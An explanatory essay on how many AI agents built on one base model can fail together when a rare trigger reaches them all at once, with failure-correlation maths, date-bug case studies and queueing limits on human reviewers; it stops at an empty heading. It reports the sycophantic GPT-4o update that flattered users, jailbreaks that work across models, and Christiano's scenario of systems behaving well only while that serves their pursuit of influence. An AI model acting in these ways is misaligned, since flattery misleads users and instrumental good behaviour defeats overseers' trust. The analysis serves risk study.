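# When many AI agents built on one model meet the same rare situation at once

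## What does it mean for many agents to fail together?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or a vehicle, with limited human direction. Some agents book travel or answer customers' complaints, while others write and run code or drive taxis. Many recent agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe the rest of such an agent as scaffolding, which consists of software tools, a memory, and protocols for exchanging messages.

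A base model is a trained model on which many separate products and agents run, and a copy is one running instance of it. Copies share the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. They may differ in what the customer adds, such as instructions, tools and data. A travel agency and a hospital can run seemingly unrelated products on the same weights.

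The reasons to expect very many agents to run on a few base models are mostly economic. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that training a leading model is expensive but software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of instances. They add that spending more on training still produces a better model, which makes it hard for developers with less money to compete using smaller models. Only well-resourced organisations can then build frontier models, and everyone else builds on top of those. Hammond and colleagues think a small number of similar models will probably power many agents if current trends continue. They give no figures for the costs or the degree of concentration.

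### Two conditions

Suppose a base model tends to act wrongly in some unusual situation. Every copy of the model has the same tendency, which makes it a shared flaw. The situation that brings it out is the trigger. If the trigger is rare, a shared flaw can go unnoticed for a long time, even in a widely used model.

For many agents to fail together, they must share a flaw and meet the situation that triggers it at the same time, from one outside cause (common exposure). If they share the flaw but meet the trigger independently and at different times (scattered exposure), similar incidents occur a few at a time. Under common exposure without a shared flaw, all the agents face a difficult situation, but some cope and others don't.

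Failures that coincide more often than independent failures would are correlated. The failure correlation, written ρ, puts a number on this: 0 for independent failures, 1 for failures that always coincide. For two agents that each fail with probability *p*,

ρ = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Take 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. On average, ten fail per day, whatever the correlation ρ between their failures. At ρ = 0, the daily count almost always stays between 1 and 20. At ρ = 1, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. A test that reports only the average failure rate gives 1 percent in both cases. ρ depends on how triggers reach the agents as well as on the model, so the same weights give a low ρ where triggers arrive one agent at a time and a high ρ where a single event delivers the trigger to every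 agent.

For example, agents that rebook travellers after an airline cancels a flight might all be built on a base model that treats two airports in one city as the same place. These agents would occasionally book a connection that nobody could catch.

| | Scattered exposure | Common exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Individual cancellations through the year strand one traveller at a time, always in the same way. The developer can spot the pattern in the complaints. | A snowstorm closes a large airport one evening, and thousands of agents book impossible connections before anyone notices. |
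| Different base models | Individual cancellations bring out assorted mistakes that have little to do with one another. | The storm reaches every agent, but only those whose model confuses the airports strand their travellers. |

The table simplifies somewhat by using "same base model" as a stand-in for "shared flaw". Different models can have the same flaw. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) cites studies finding that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, often work on several models. Hammond and colleagues suggest this is because developers train on largely overlapping data and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Copies of the same model can also differ, since one customer's instructions or extra training may happen to remove a flaw that another customer's copies keep. Measurement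 is needed to find out how far real models share their errors.

### Contagion, outages and coordination

In contagion, failure passes from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others in which one doctored image spread through simulated populations of up to a million agents as infected agents passed it on in ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach everyone grew only with the logarithm of the population. In a small test of their own, Hammond and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite each of 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions about it. Without any outside event, errors introduced by the rewriting reduced the model's accuracy from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

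The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Cutting the connections between agents stops contagion, but it does nothing for the rebooking agents in the snowstorm, which never exchanged a message. Reid and colleagues separate the two for this or a similar reason. Their list of six failure modes includes "monoculture collapse", in which agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, as a separate entry from cascading failures and from conformity bias, in which agents persuade each other of an error. Each process can still make the other worse. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on its neighbour, so contagion also spreads easily through a population of copies.

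A provider outage is a simpler case. When the company that hosts a base model suffers a fault, every product on that model stops at the same time. These failures are certainly correlated, and Hammond and colleagues partly have them in mind when they call base models critical nodes in a network. But an agent that merely stops has done nothing wrong, and the subject here is agents that keep running and act wrongly. An agent's fallback is what it does when it is unsure or cut off, such as stopping or asking a human. The distinction is less clear when the fallback is itself harmful in the circumstances, because the loss of service is then the trigger and the fallback is the shared flaw. Several robotaxi stoppages have happened roughly this way.

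That leaves deliberate coordination, where agents act alike because each takes account of the others. To separate this from plain sameness, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and human subjects open questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. Some subjects were rewarded for any valid answer, some only for matching another player of the same kind, and some only for differing from that player. The researchers use "primary monoculture" for sameness that appears without a reward for it, and "strategic monoculture" for changes in sameness in response to the reward. The models showed both, and copies of one model matched each other more often than humans did even when only differing was rewarded.

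Shared flaws belong on the primary side. Copies of a model can all fail in the same minute without communicating or sharing an aim, because the same weights received the same kind of input. Thousands of agents making an identical mistake is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a plan. Anwar and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues both treat collusion separately, and its remedies (watching for hidden messages, restricting communication channels) would not address a shared flaw.

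### The other sense of "algorithmic monoculture"

A monoculture is a population of crops, computers or agents that are nearly identical in the respect that matters. "Algorithmic monoculture" has an established meaning in computer science and economics that differs from the storm case. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use it for a state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". They open with the familiar worry about shocks, comparing shared algorithms to crops that one pathogen can destroy, then set it aside to ask whether monoculture does harm when nothing unusual happens.

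In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that one vendor offers to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, so the firm that hires second gets the second name. With an independent ranking, that firm would often have found its first choice still available. They assume that when two independent rankings disagree about the top applicant, the top name on a list is still worth more on average than the second. They also assume that the firm hiring second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does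 best to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires together would have been better if both firms had kept their human evaluators. This does not happen with a near-perfect algorithm, because the firms then hire the two best people.

This may not matter much in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves other models of monoculture open. I would not expect the hiring result to carry over to a rare trigger.

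The version closest to everyday concern is about the applicant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study what they call outcome homogenization, in which one person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. They note that some 700 companies, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor of hiring software, HireVue. If the same system screens an applicant everywhere, a quirk in it can shut that person out of a whole job market. Their measure is a ratio:

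*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates).

Say two firms each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were independent, 1 percent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If the share is actually 5 percent, *H* is 5 and ρ is about 0.44.

Bommasani and colleagues tested this on three datasets from fairness research and found that systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. To their surprise, sharing a base model gave mixed results, and much depended on how the developer adapted the model. Training only a small final layer on top of it led to more homogeneous outcomes than finetuning, which adjusts the model's own weights.

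Outcome homogenization and the storm case both result from one flaw shared by many systems, but in homogenization the failures affect the same person across several applications and don't have to happen at the same time. An applicant who gets the same mistaken rejection in March, June and October has experienced outcome homogenization, even if no two systems failed on the same day. In the snowstorm, thousands of travellers are stranded at the same time, but each is stranded only once, and no traveller is failed by every agent. Findings about homogenization therefore provide good evidence about shared flaws but none about common exposure.

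### Where the concern comes from

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early description of this kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagined a world that had handed much of its work to automated systems and could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". The failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to a local shock, and as the disturbance grew, more systems would face conditions increasingly unlike those in their training.

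Christiano describes a slightly different mechanism from the one discussed here, and does not mention a shared base model. The systems in his story seek influence and behave well only while doing so is the best way to get it, so a catastrophe changes all their incentives together. His cascade also involves a good deal of contagion. He offers a scenario without data, and concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true as told. Two of his ideas still apply to systems that don't seek influence. An outside shock can make automated systems fail at the same moment, and if people fix small failures promptly, he wrote, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

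Anwar and colleagues explicitly link correlated failure to shared base models. They use the term "foundationality" to describe how many deployed instances share similar or identical learned components because pretraining, the long first phase of training, is so expensive. They see benefits as well as risks in this, since similar agents may find it easier to cooperate. They ask whether developers could make agents diverse enough to protect against correlated failure, perhaps by prompting each one with a different personality or set of ethical principles, or by finetuning for variety, but they leave the question open.

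Hammond and colleagues call this concern homogeneity and correlated failures, and argue that agents built on a few similar models will share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. The argument takes up one paragraph of a long survey and includes no experiment, estimate of ρ or count of how many agents depend on which model. Part of the difficulty is that developers mostly test agents individually. Reid and colleagues warn that such tests may miss monoculture collapse, which only appears when many agents run at once.

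## What can put thousands of agents in the same rare situation at the same moment?

Other kinds of events besides a snowstorm at a large airport can cause common exposure. For each kind, it helps to know what puts the agents in the same situation at the same time, how much notice anyone gets, and which agents avoid it.

Insurers have begun to classify these events because a single one could bring claims on many policies, a problem they call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes single points of failure (such as a cloud company that many products depend on), outside triggers that hit otherwise independent deployments, and harmful interactions among agents. The table below adds calendar dates and physical events, which are not on that list, and groups the rest slightly differently.

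| Trigger | What lines the agents up | Warning | Which agents escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date or clock value | The calendar | Often years | Those with different date-handling code |
| A regional physical event | Geography | Days for a storm, almost none for an earthquake | Those working elsewhere |
| A market or news shock | The same prices and headlines | Sometimes a scheduled time, rarely the content | Those with no decision to make that day |
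| A false or corrupted source | A feed or file that all of them read | Usually none | Those that use or check a second source |
| A provider's update or withdrawal | The provider's release schedule | Whatever the provider gives | Those on a fixed version or another provider's model |
| One hostile input sent to many agents | The attacker | None | Those it can't reach or doesn't fool |
| The agents' own combined actions | A market, road or website that they share | A short build-up that may look normal | Those outside the shared setting |

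The kinds overlap in practice. An attacker might corrupt a source, for instance, or a storm might set off a market shock.

### A date: the Zune 30

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune 30 music players froze across the world. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008), issued that day, attributes the fault to a bug in the clock driver, the software that runs the player's internal clock. The Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) reports an estimate of 1 million affected devices.

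The clock stored the date as a count of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. To turn the count into a year and a day of the year, the software subtracted one year's worth of days at a time. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduces the code. In simplified form:

```
start with year = 1980
while days > 365:
    if year is a leap year:
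        if days > 366:
            subtract 366 from days; add 1 to year
    otherwise:
        subtract 365 from days; add 1 to year
```

On 31 December 2008 the count was 10,593. (The Princeton post has 10,592, which is one too few but doesn't affect the explanation.) The years 1980 to 2007 account for 10,227 of those days, so the routine reached 2008 with 366 days left. It should have stopped there, since 31 December is day 366 of a leap year, but the loop continued because 366 is more than 365. As 2008 was a leap year, the routine then checked whether more than 366 days were left. There weren't, so nothing changed, and the loop started again with the same numbers. According to an engineer's post on a Microsoft blog, the player checked the date while starting up, so the endless loop froze the whole device.

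The dates on either side cause no trouble:

| Date | Days left, and year reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | 365, in 2007 | Stops correctly |
| 30 December 2008 | 365, in 2008 | Stops correctly |
| 31 December 2008 | 366, in 2008 | Loops forever |
| 1 January 2009 | 367, in 2008 | Subtracts 366 and stops at day 1 of 2009 |

The loop can get stuck only when exactly 366 days remain in a leap year, which happens only on 31 December. The previous such date was in 2004, almost two years before the player went on sale. Every Zune 30 with this code had the flaw from the start, but none with a correctly set clock could show it before 31 December 2008. A tester could have found it at any time by setting the clock forward.

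The trigger also went away when the date changed. Microsoft told owners to let the battery run down, wait for 1 January and recharge. Eight in ten respondents to a fan site's poll said their players were working again that day, according to the Los Angeles Times. Kaplan (2009), a Microsoft employee whose own player froze, defended the advice in the blog post *Zune in the zone*, arguing that no update could have arrived before the next day.

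Other Zune models were not affected because the faulty driver was for a part found only in the Zune 30, according to the company's FAQ, which Kaplan reproduces. An anonymous commenter on the Princeton post claimed that the code came from the chipmaker Freescale and that Toshiba's Gigabeat player had the same bug. If so, the bug affected another brand's player but not the other Zune models.

Dates can also cause failures that don't go away the next day. In March 2025, older models of Google's Chromecast, a device for playing video and music on televisions and speakers, stopped working with Google's apps. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* traces this to a ten-year certificate that showed the devices were genuine and expired on 9 March. Apparently nobody at Google had renewed it. Unofficial apps such as VLC still worked, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days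 To Weeks Away*. Google (2025) asked owners not to reset their devices, and on 20 March it was still sending out an app update for people who had already reset theirs.

These gadgets stopped working, which is fairly harmless. An AI agent that misread a date might keep working and pay invoices or cancel subscriptions by the wrong deadline.

### Physical events and shocks to markets or news

A power cut, flood or earthquake puts every agent working in the affected area in the same situation at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did with a robotaxi fleet. Such events are local, which limits the damage. A company with vehicles in ten cities will usually have trouble in only one of them.

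That limit doesn't apply to software agents in the same way. They run in data centres that may be far from the people they serve, so a local fault can affect customers on another continent. Trout and colleagues say that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold roughly 60 percent of cloud services, and warn that a region-wide outage at any of them could degrade or disable many agents at once. The more relevant case here is an agent that loses only part of its service. For example, it might still be able to place orders but not to check whether an earlier order went through.

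Market prices and news headlines reach every agent that follows them within moments, wherever the agents run. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that financial firms' agents, built on similar base models and overlapping data, may settle on similar strategies without collaborating. The firms could then all buy or sell together, faster than human traders would. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

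Some shocks, such as interest-rate decisions, have a scheduled time but an unknown outcome. Court rulings are similar. Trout and colleagues point out that one appellate ruling can raise the legal liability of many otherwise unconnected companies at once. The ruling could also cause agents to fail, because copies of a base model share a training cutoff date. Unless they look up the current law, they will all be out of date in the same way after the ruling.

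### A source that every agent reads

On 7 January 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed to start for many users. According to the blogger mldangelo's reconstruction, the cause was a date in a list of the changes in each version, which Claude Code downloaded. Claude Code read the version numbers from the list's headings. When version 2.1.0 came out, an automated process added the release date to the heading, and the program crashed because it couldn't interpret a version number followed by a date.

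Staying on an older version, the usual way to avoid a bad release, didn't protect users, because older versions downloaded the same file. Anthropic removed the date from the file within two hours, but the blogger notes that the program itself still couldn't handle a malformed version number.

A well-formed but false source may be more dangerous than a crash, which at least makes it obvious that something is wrong. Agents can read the false source without any error and act on it. In simulated markets, false commentary shown to all the language-model traders has made their mistakes coincide. An agent may avoid the mistake by checking a second source, but only if that source didn't copy from the first.

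### The provider changes the model

A provider can also install a new flaw in every copy at nearly the same time by updating the model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical work with purely illustrative numbers, describes a fault in a shared model as reaching every agent at once. This is almost literally true of an update, but slightly misleading for an old flaw, which may already be in every agent without causing failures until something triggers it.

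In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday and completed it on Friday.
- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the problem.
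- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* includes his post and puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. Not all of them would have used it over those few days, but they shared one default model. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

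The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the model's release, automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Although people at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time, the release process had no specific test for it. The company went with the users' positive response over the experts' doubts and later called this the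 wrong decision.

The comparison test resembled a staged rollout, in which a developer releases a change to a small share of systems first and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. It didn't help here because it measured something close to approval, and people often approve of being flattered. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Trout and colleagues write that OpenAI "knowingly" made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI says that it was trying to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and that it didn't notice the model had become more flattering. That version serves OpenAI's interests, but in it the company also admits to overriding its own testers, which reflects badly on it. The evidence better supports the explanation that nobody measured a known risk than the explanation that OpenAI made the model more flattering on purpose.

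It is harder to establish which products didn't receive the update. OpenAI describes it as an update to ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT runs a custom version of GPT-4o, so separate products built on other versions probably didn't receive it. Some customers can also control when they take an update. For instance, Anthropic (2026) lets organisations specify which versions of the Claude Code program their staff may run, although fixing the program's version doesn't necessarily fix the model behind it.

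Withdrawing a model can also cause trouble. Trout and colleagues warn that when a provider retires a widely used model, the risks to many businesses may change together. If most of them move to the recommended replacement, they will meet its unfamiliar flaws in the same few weeks. Trout and colleagues also report that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. This is useful when a model disappears, but a backup that takes over only when the first model stops responding would not have helped with GPT-4o, which kept answering throughout.

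### Hostile inputs and the agents' own actions

Most of these situations arise by chance, but an attacker searches for one and chooses when to create it, so years of trouble-free use are weak evidence that agents are safe from attack. Trout and colleagues mention jailbreaks that work on nearly every model and weaknesses in the protocols that most agents use to connect to tools. They also cite a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' records.

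Reportedly, attacks capable of disrupting agents across the whole technology have so far only been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Security researchers found most of the documented weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale, and frequent patching shortens the time attackers have to exploit a weakness. This is somewhat reassuring about the past, but an attacker with a working method has good reason to keep it secret until using it.

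Agents can also create the rare situation themselves. Suppose the rebooking agents from the snowstorm example all handle airports correctly and all choose the same late train. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they overload the train and leave the agents competing for alternatives that their developers never tested. As noted earlier, Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one model match each other even when they are rewarded only for differing. This suggests that such overloads will be more common among copies than among people.

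The best-known precedent is the financial markets' Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) attributes it to trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb beginning to act in unison. Trout and colleagues give a smaller example from early 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Nobody planned this loop, which depended on many conversations feeding into the same internet.

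### Which triggers can developers list in advance?

Developers can list dates and outages and test for them. They can set a test clock to the last day of a leap year, check when certificates expire, or disconnect a group of agents from its cloud provider and see what they do. But somebody has to think of each case and run the test. Kaplan was embarrassed that the Zune bug got through after Microsoft had put so much work into time-related faults following problems with daylight saving time in 2007. He expected 31 December of a leap year to become a permanent test case.

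Developers can usually tell that false sources, hostile inputs or crowds of agents could put their agents in a rare situation, but not what that situation will be. For example, they may know that all their agents read one price feed and can test what happens if it stops sending prices, but they can't list every false but believable price it might send. Simulations with many agents may reveal some of the situations that agents create together, though only for the mix of agents and conditions that the testers chose.

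OpenAI's list of tests lacked one for sycophancy, and the company has said that it is adding one. It also concedes that "We can't predict every issue" and expects real-world use to reveal some of what its tests miss. Use revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because users had the relevant kinds of conversation with it every day. Ordinary use could not have exposed the Zune fault before 31 December 2008, however many people owned the player.

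## Why do simultaneous failures teach less than scattered ones?

If each Zune 30 had reached its bad date on a different day, a few would have frozen soon after going on sale, and Microsoft could have repaired the rest before their dates came. Instead, every player froze on the same day, so it was too late to protect any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 agents run on one base model, and a shared flaw makes an agent fail whenever it meets a certain rare situation. Each agent meets that situation once a century on average. The developer starts a repair as soon as one agent fails, and the repair takes a week and reaches every agent.

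When exposures are scattered, the agents together meet the trigger about 100 times a year, so the first failure comes after about 3.7 days on average. About two more agents fail during the week of repair work, so the flaw causes about three failures before it is fixed.

Under common exposure, a single outside event delivers the trigger to all 10,000 agents, again once a century on average. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, so most likely no agent fails during the decade. If the event comes, all 10,000 fail at once, and the repair arrives a week later, too late to prevent any of those failures. The expected loss over ten years is about 952 failures.

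Without repairs, both cases would average 100 failures a year, or 1,000 over ten years. Learning from the first failure prevents about 997 of these under scattered exposure but only about 48 under common exposure. If the developer could finish the repair in a day, expected failures under scattered exposure would fall from about 3 to 1.3, while the number under common exposure would barely change.

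A clean record is also much weaker evidence under common exposure. Suppose a developer with 10,000 agents wants to be 95 percent confident that an agent meets the trigger less than once a century. With scattered exposure, 11 days without a failure would be enough. With common exposure it would take 300 years, because agents that all meet the trigger at the same time provide no more evidence about its frequency than one agent does.

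### The same agents on ten models

Now divide the agents among ten base models, with 1,000 agents each, and give every model its own flaw and its own trigger.

| Over ten years | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered exposure: average wait for a model's first failure | 3.7 days | 37 days |
| Scattered exposure: expected failures | 3 | 12 |
| Common exposure: chance of at least one event | 9.5% | 63% |
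| Common exposure: failures in one event | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Common exposure: expected failures | 952 | 952 |

With scattered exposure, ten models are worse than one because each developer has a tenth as many agents to learn from and has to discover its own model's flaw. With common exposure, the expected loss is the same because each model still has a 9.5 percent chance of losing all its agents. But each loss is smaller, and the first usually comes sooner.

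A shared model therefore helps learning when exposure is scattered, because one failure leads to a repair for every agent, but it harms learning when all the agents are exposed at once. The first lesson then comes after a century on average and 10,000 failures, rather than after ten years and 1,000 failures with ten models. With ten models, 9,000 agents would still be working after the first event, and some of them could take over from those that failed.

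The expected loss stays at 952 only if nine developers learn nothing from the tenth one's disaster. If the first disaster led all ten to find and repair their own flaws, the expected loss would fall to about 630. That is optimistic because the flaws are different, although developers could at least copy each other's tests.

### How many independent agents is a population worth?

Real populations mostly lie somewhere between these extremes. In the one-model example, the failure correlation ρ between two agents' results in a given year is 0 under scattered exposure and 1 under common exposure. For values in between, let σ² be the variance of one agent's result, a measure of how much it varies from year to year. If every pair among *n* agents has the same ρ, the variance of their average result is

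(1 − ρ)σ²/*n* + ρσ².

The variance of the agents' summed results contains *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. The second term shrinks as the population grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*, so adding agents can't bring the variance below ρσ². *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses the same formula to explain why mistakes by similar trading agents don't cancel out in a large market.

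An average over *m* independent agents has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of agents:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have long used this correction, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes. A pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers.

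For the 10,000 agents in the example, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the formulas give:

| ρ | Effective number of agents | Standard deviation of yearly failures (the mean is 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 315 |
| 1 | 1 | 995 |

Even a small correlation makes a large difference. At ρ = 0.1, 10,000 agents count as about 10 independent ones, and so would a million. Language models can be more correlated than that. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a test in which nine AI judges were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44.

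However, ρ doesn't determine how bad the worst year could be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a convenient interpretation in which all the agents behave identically with probability ρ and make independent errors the rest of the time. If ρ is 0.1, about 100 of the 10,000 agents fail in nine years out of ten. In the remaining years either none fail or all do, and all fail about once in 1,000 years overall. But ρ is also 0.1 if an event hits about 1,090 agents every 11 years and nothing happens otherwise. The developer of the first population regularly has failures to study, though perhaps not from the flaw that matters most. The second population can go a decade without a failure, and its worst event is about a tenth the size. A developer or insurer would want to know which population it had, but couldn't tell from ρ alone.

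In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) divide each agent's harm into a common shock and an individual part, then average the harm over the worst few percent of outcomes, a measure financial regulators call expected shortfall. They prove that as the number of agents grows, the individual part settles at its mean while the common shock still counts in full. In the worked example, before any repair, the worst 5 percent of years would average about 120 failures under scattered exposure and about 2,000 under common exposure.

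The floor also limits what developers can learn by having copies of a model check one another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the chance that a fault escapes *k* reviewers built on the same model as

γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*,

where γ is the share of faults that every copy misses and *q* is the chance that a single reviewer misses any other fault. Suppose both are 5 percent. One reviewer then misses almost 10 percent of faults and two miss 5.2 percent, but a thousand still miss 5 percent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for agents that all read the same evidence and report on it. Extra copies average out the mistakes that each makes separately, but not errors in the evidence or mistakes that come from the model. For a flaw that every copy has, adding reviewers of the same kind is mostly a waste of money.

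### Shared responders run out of capacity

So far, we have counted 10,000 failures as 10,000 times as bad as one. They may be much worse if they happen at once, because people often limit the damage from an agent's mistake. For instance, a support worker can rebook a stranded traveller, and a remote operator can guide a confused robotaxi around an obstacle. These people usually serve all the agents, so they can handle scattered failures far more easily than a surge.

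A simple queue shows the effect. Each hour, the backlog is the previous backlog plus new requests minus the requests staff clear, and never less than zero. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses this rule for questions that coding agents refer to human developers. In that simulation, agents also refer more questions as neglected problems accumulate in the code.

Suppose a travel company's staff clear 120 requests an hour and ordinary business brings in 60. A snowstorm then adds extra requests for three hours. (These are again the author's own figures.)

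| Extra requests per hour | Backlog after three hours | Further time to clear it | Total time spent waiting, over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | None | Almost none |
| 500 | 1,320 | 22 hours | 16,500 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,820 | 47 hours | 70,500 hours |

Doubling the extra requests from 500 to 1,000 an hour more than quadruples the total waiting time, because more people wait and each waits longer. In the larger storm, someone who asks for help at the end of the third hour waits almost a whole day. Customers with unrelated problems join the same queue. A company that had only seen storms like the one in the first row would conclude that its support desk copes well.

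Waiting times start to rise before the staff reach their limit. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building controls into AI agents, applies a standard result from queueing theory to the people who approve agents' actions:

expected wait = (chance of having to wait) / (requests cleared per hour at full capacity − requests arriving per hour).

If staff can clear 120 requests an hour, the average wait becomes at least six times as long when arrivals rise from 114 to 119 an hour. At 120 or more, the queue keeps growing until requests slow down. *SARC* recommends adding operators, changing which actions need approval, or refusing the action by default. Refusal is sensible for a suspicious payment but less sensible for a robotaxi in the middle of a junction. A backlog of remote-assistance requests at the robotaxi company Waymo contributed to the stoppages in the San Francisco blackout.

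Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates the mismatch between remote operators and vehicles needing help if all driving in the United States were automated. He assumes that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's vehicles disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. At those rates, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could serve the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If an emergency made them all need a human driver, there would be nearly eight vehicles in Boston for every operator in the country.

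The comparison is a little unfair to the operators, who could help all of Boston's vehicles in about 40 minutes if every operator were on duty and five minutes per vehicle were still enough. But Goodall has in mind vehicles that need somebody to drive them throughout the emergency, so operators couldn't move on to the next one. The 2018 rate is also old, but a better one would probably make the mismatch worse, because a company whose vehicles rarely need help has less reason to employ people to provide it.

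Large support centres normally need proportionally fewer spare staff than small ones because independent requests tend to even out. This advantage disappears when requests arrive in large batches. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) proves that the number of staff must then grow in direct proportion to the batch size. It also shows that such a centre can make people wait even when its average utilisation is low, so a manager who looks only at how busy the staff are would see no reason to hire more.

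A 2019 version of the paper applied the theory to remote operators of driverless vehicles. A vehicle in difficulty would simulate several possible futures and send each one to the operators, so a single vehicle created a batch of requests. The mathematics is the same if the batch comes from many vehicles that meet one event, but the cost changes. Few companies will pay thousands of people to stand by for an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next ten years.

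Overloaded people also make worse decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions. Reviewers who face constant requests for approval begin to approve them by reflex, or trust the agent too much to notice an error. This can go on for a long time before any serious failure gets through, so a review process may appear to work when it no longer does. Nagaraj and Lee model a similar effect. In a bad state, more of the agents' capabilities can cause harm just as the controls on them become less effective.

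Simultaneous requests can also exhaust shared resources other than human attention. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. They point out that correlation multiplies the variance of total demand by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ, where *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their requests, so extreme demand becomes more common. Larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Agents making random requests at a rate matched to the supply would have overloaded it in roughly 26 to 31 percent.

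Correlation can't fully explain that result. If average demand stays within a supply of one or two units, overloads can occur in at most two thirds of rounds, whatever the pattern of requests. The larger models must therefore also have asked too often. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models, and they tested only a handful of agents, far fewer than a population of thousands. The experiment is stronger evidence that language models share scarce resources badly than that similarity is the reason.

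### Testing the assumptions

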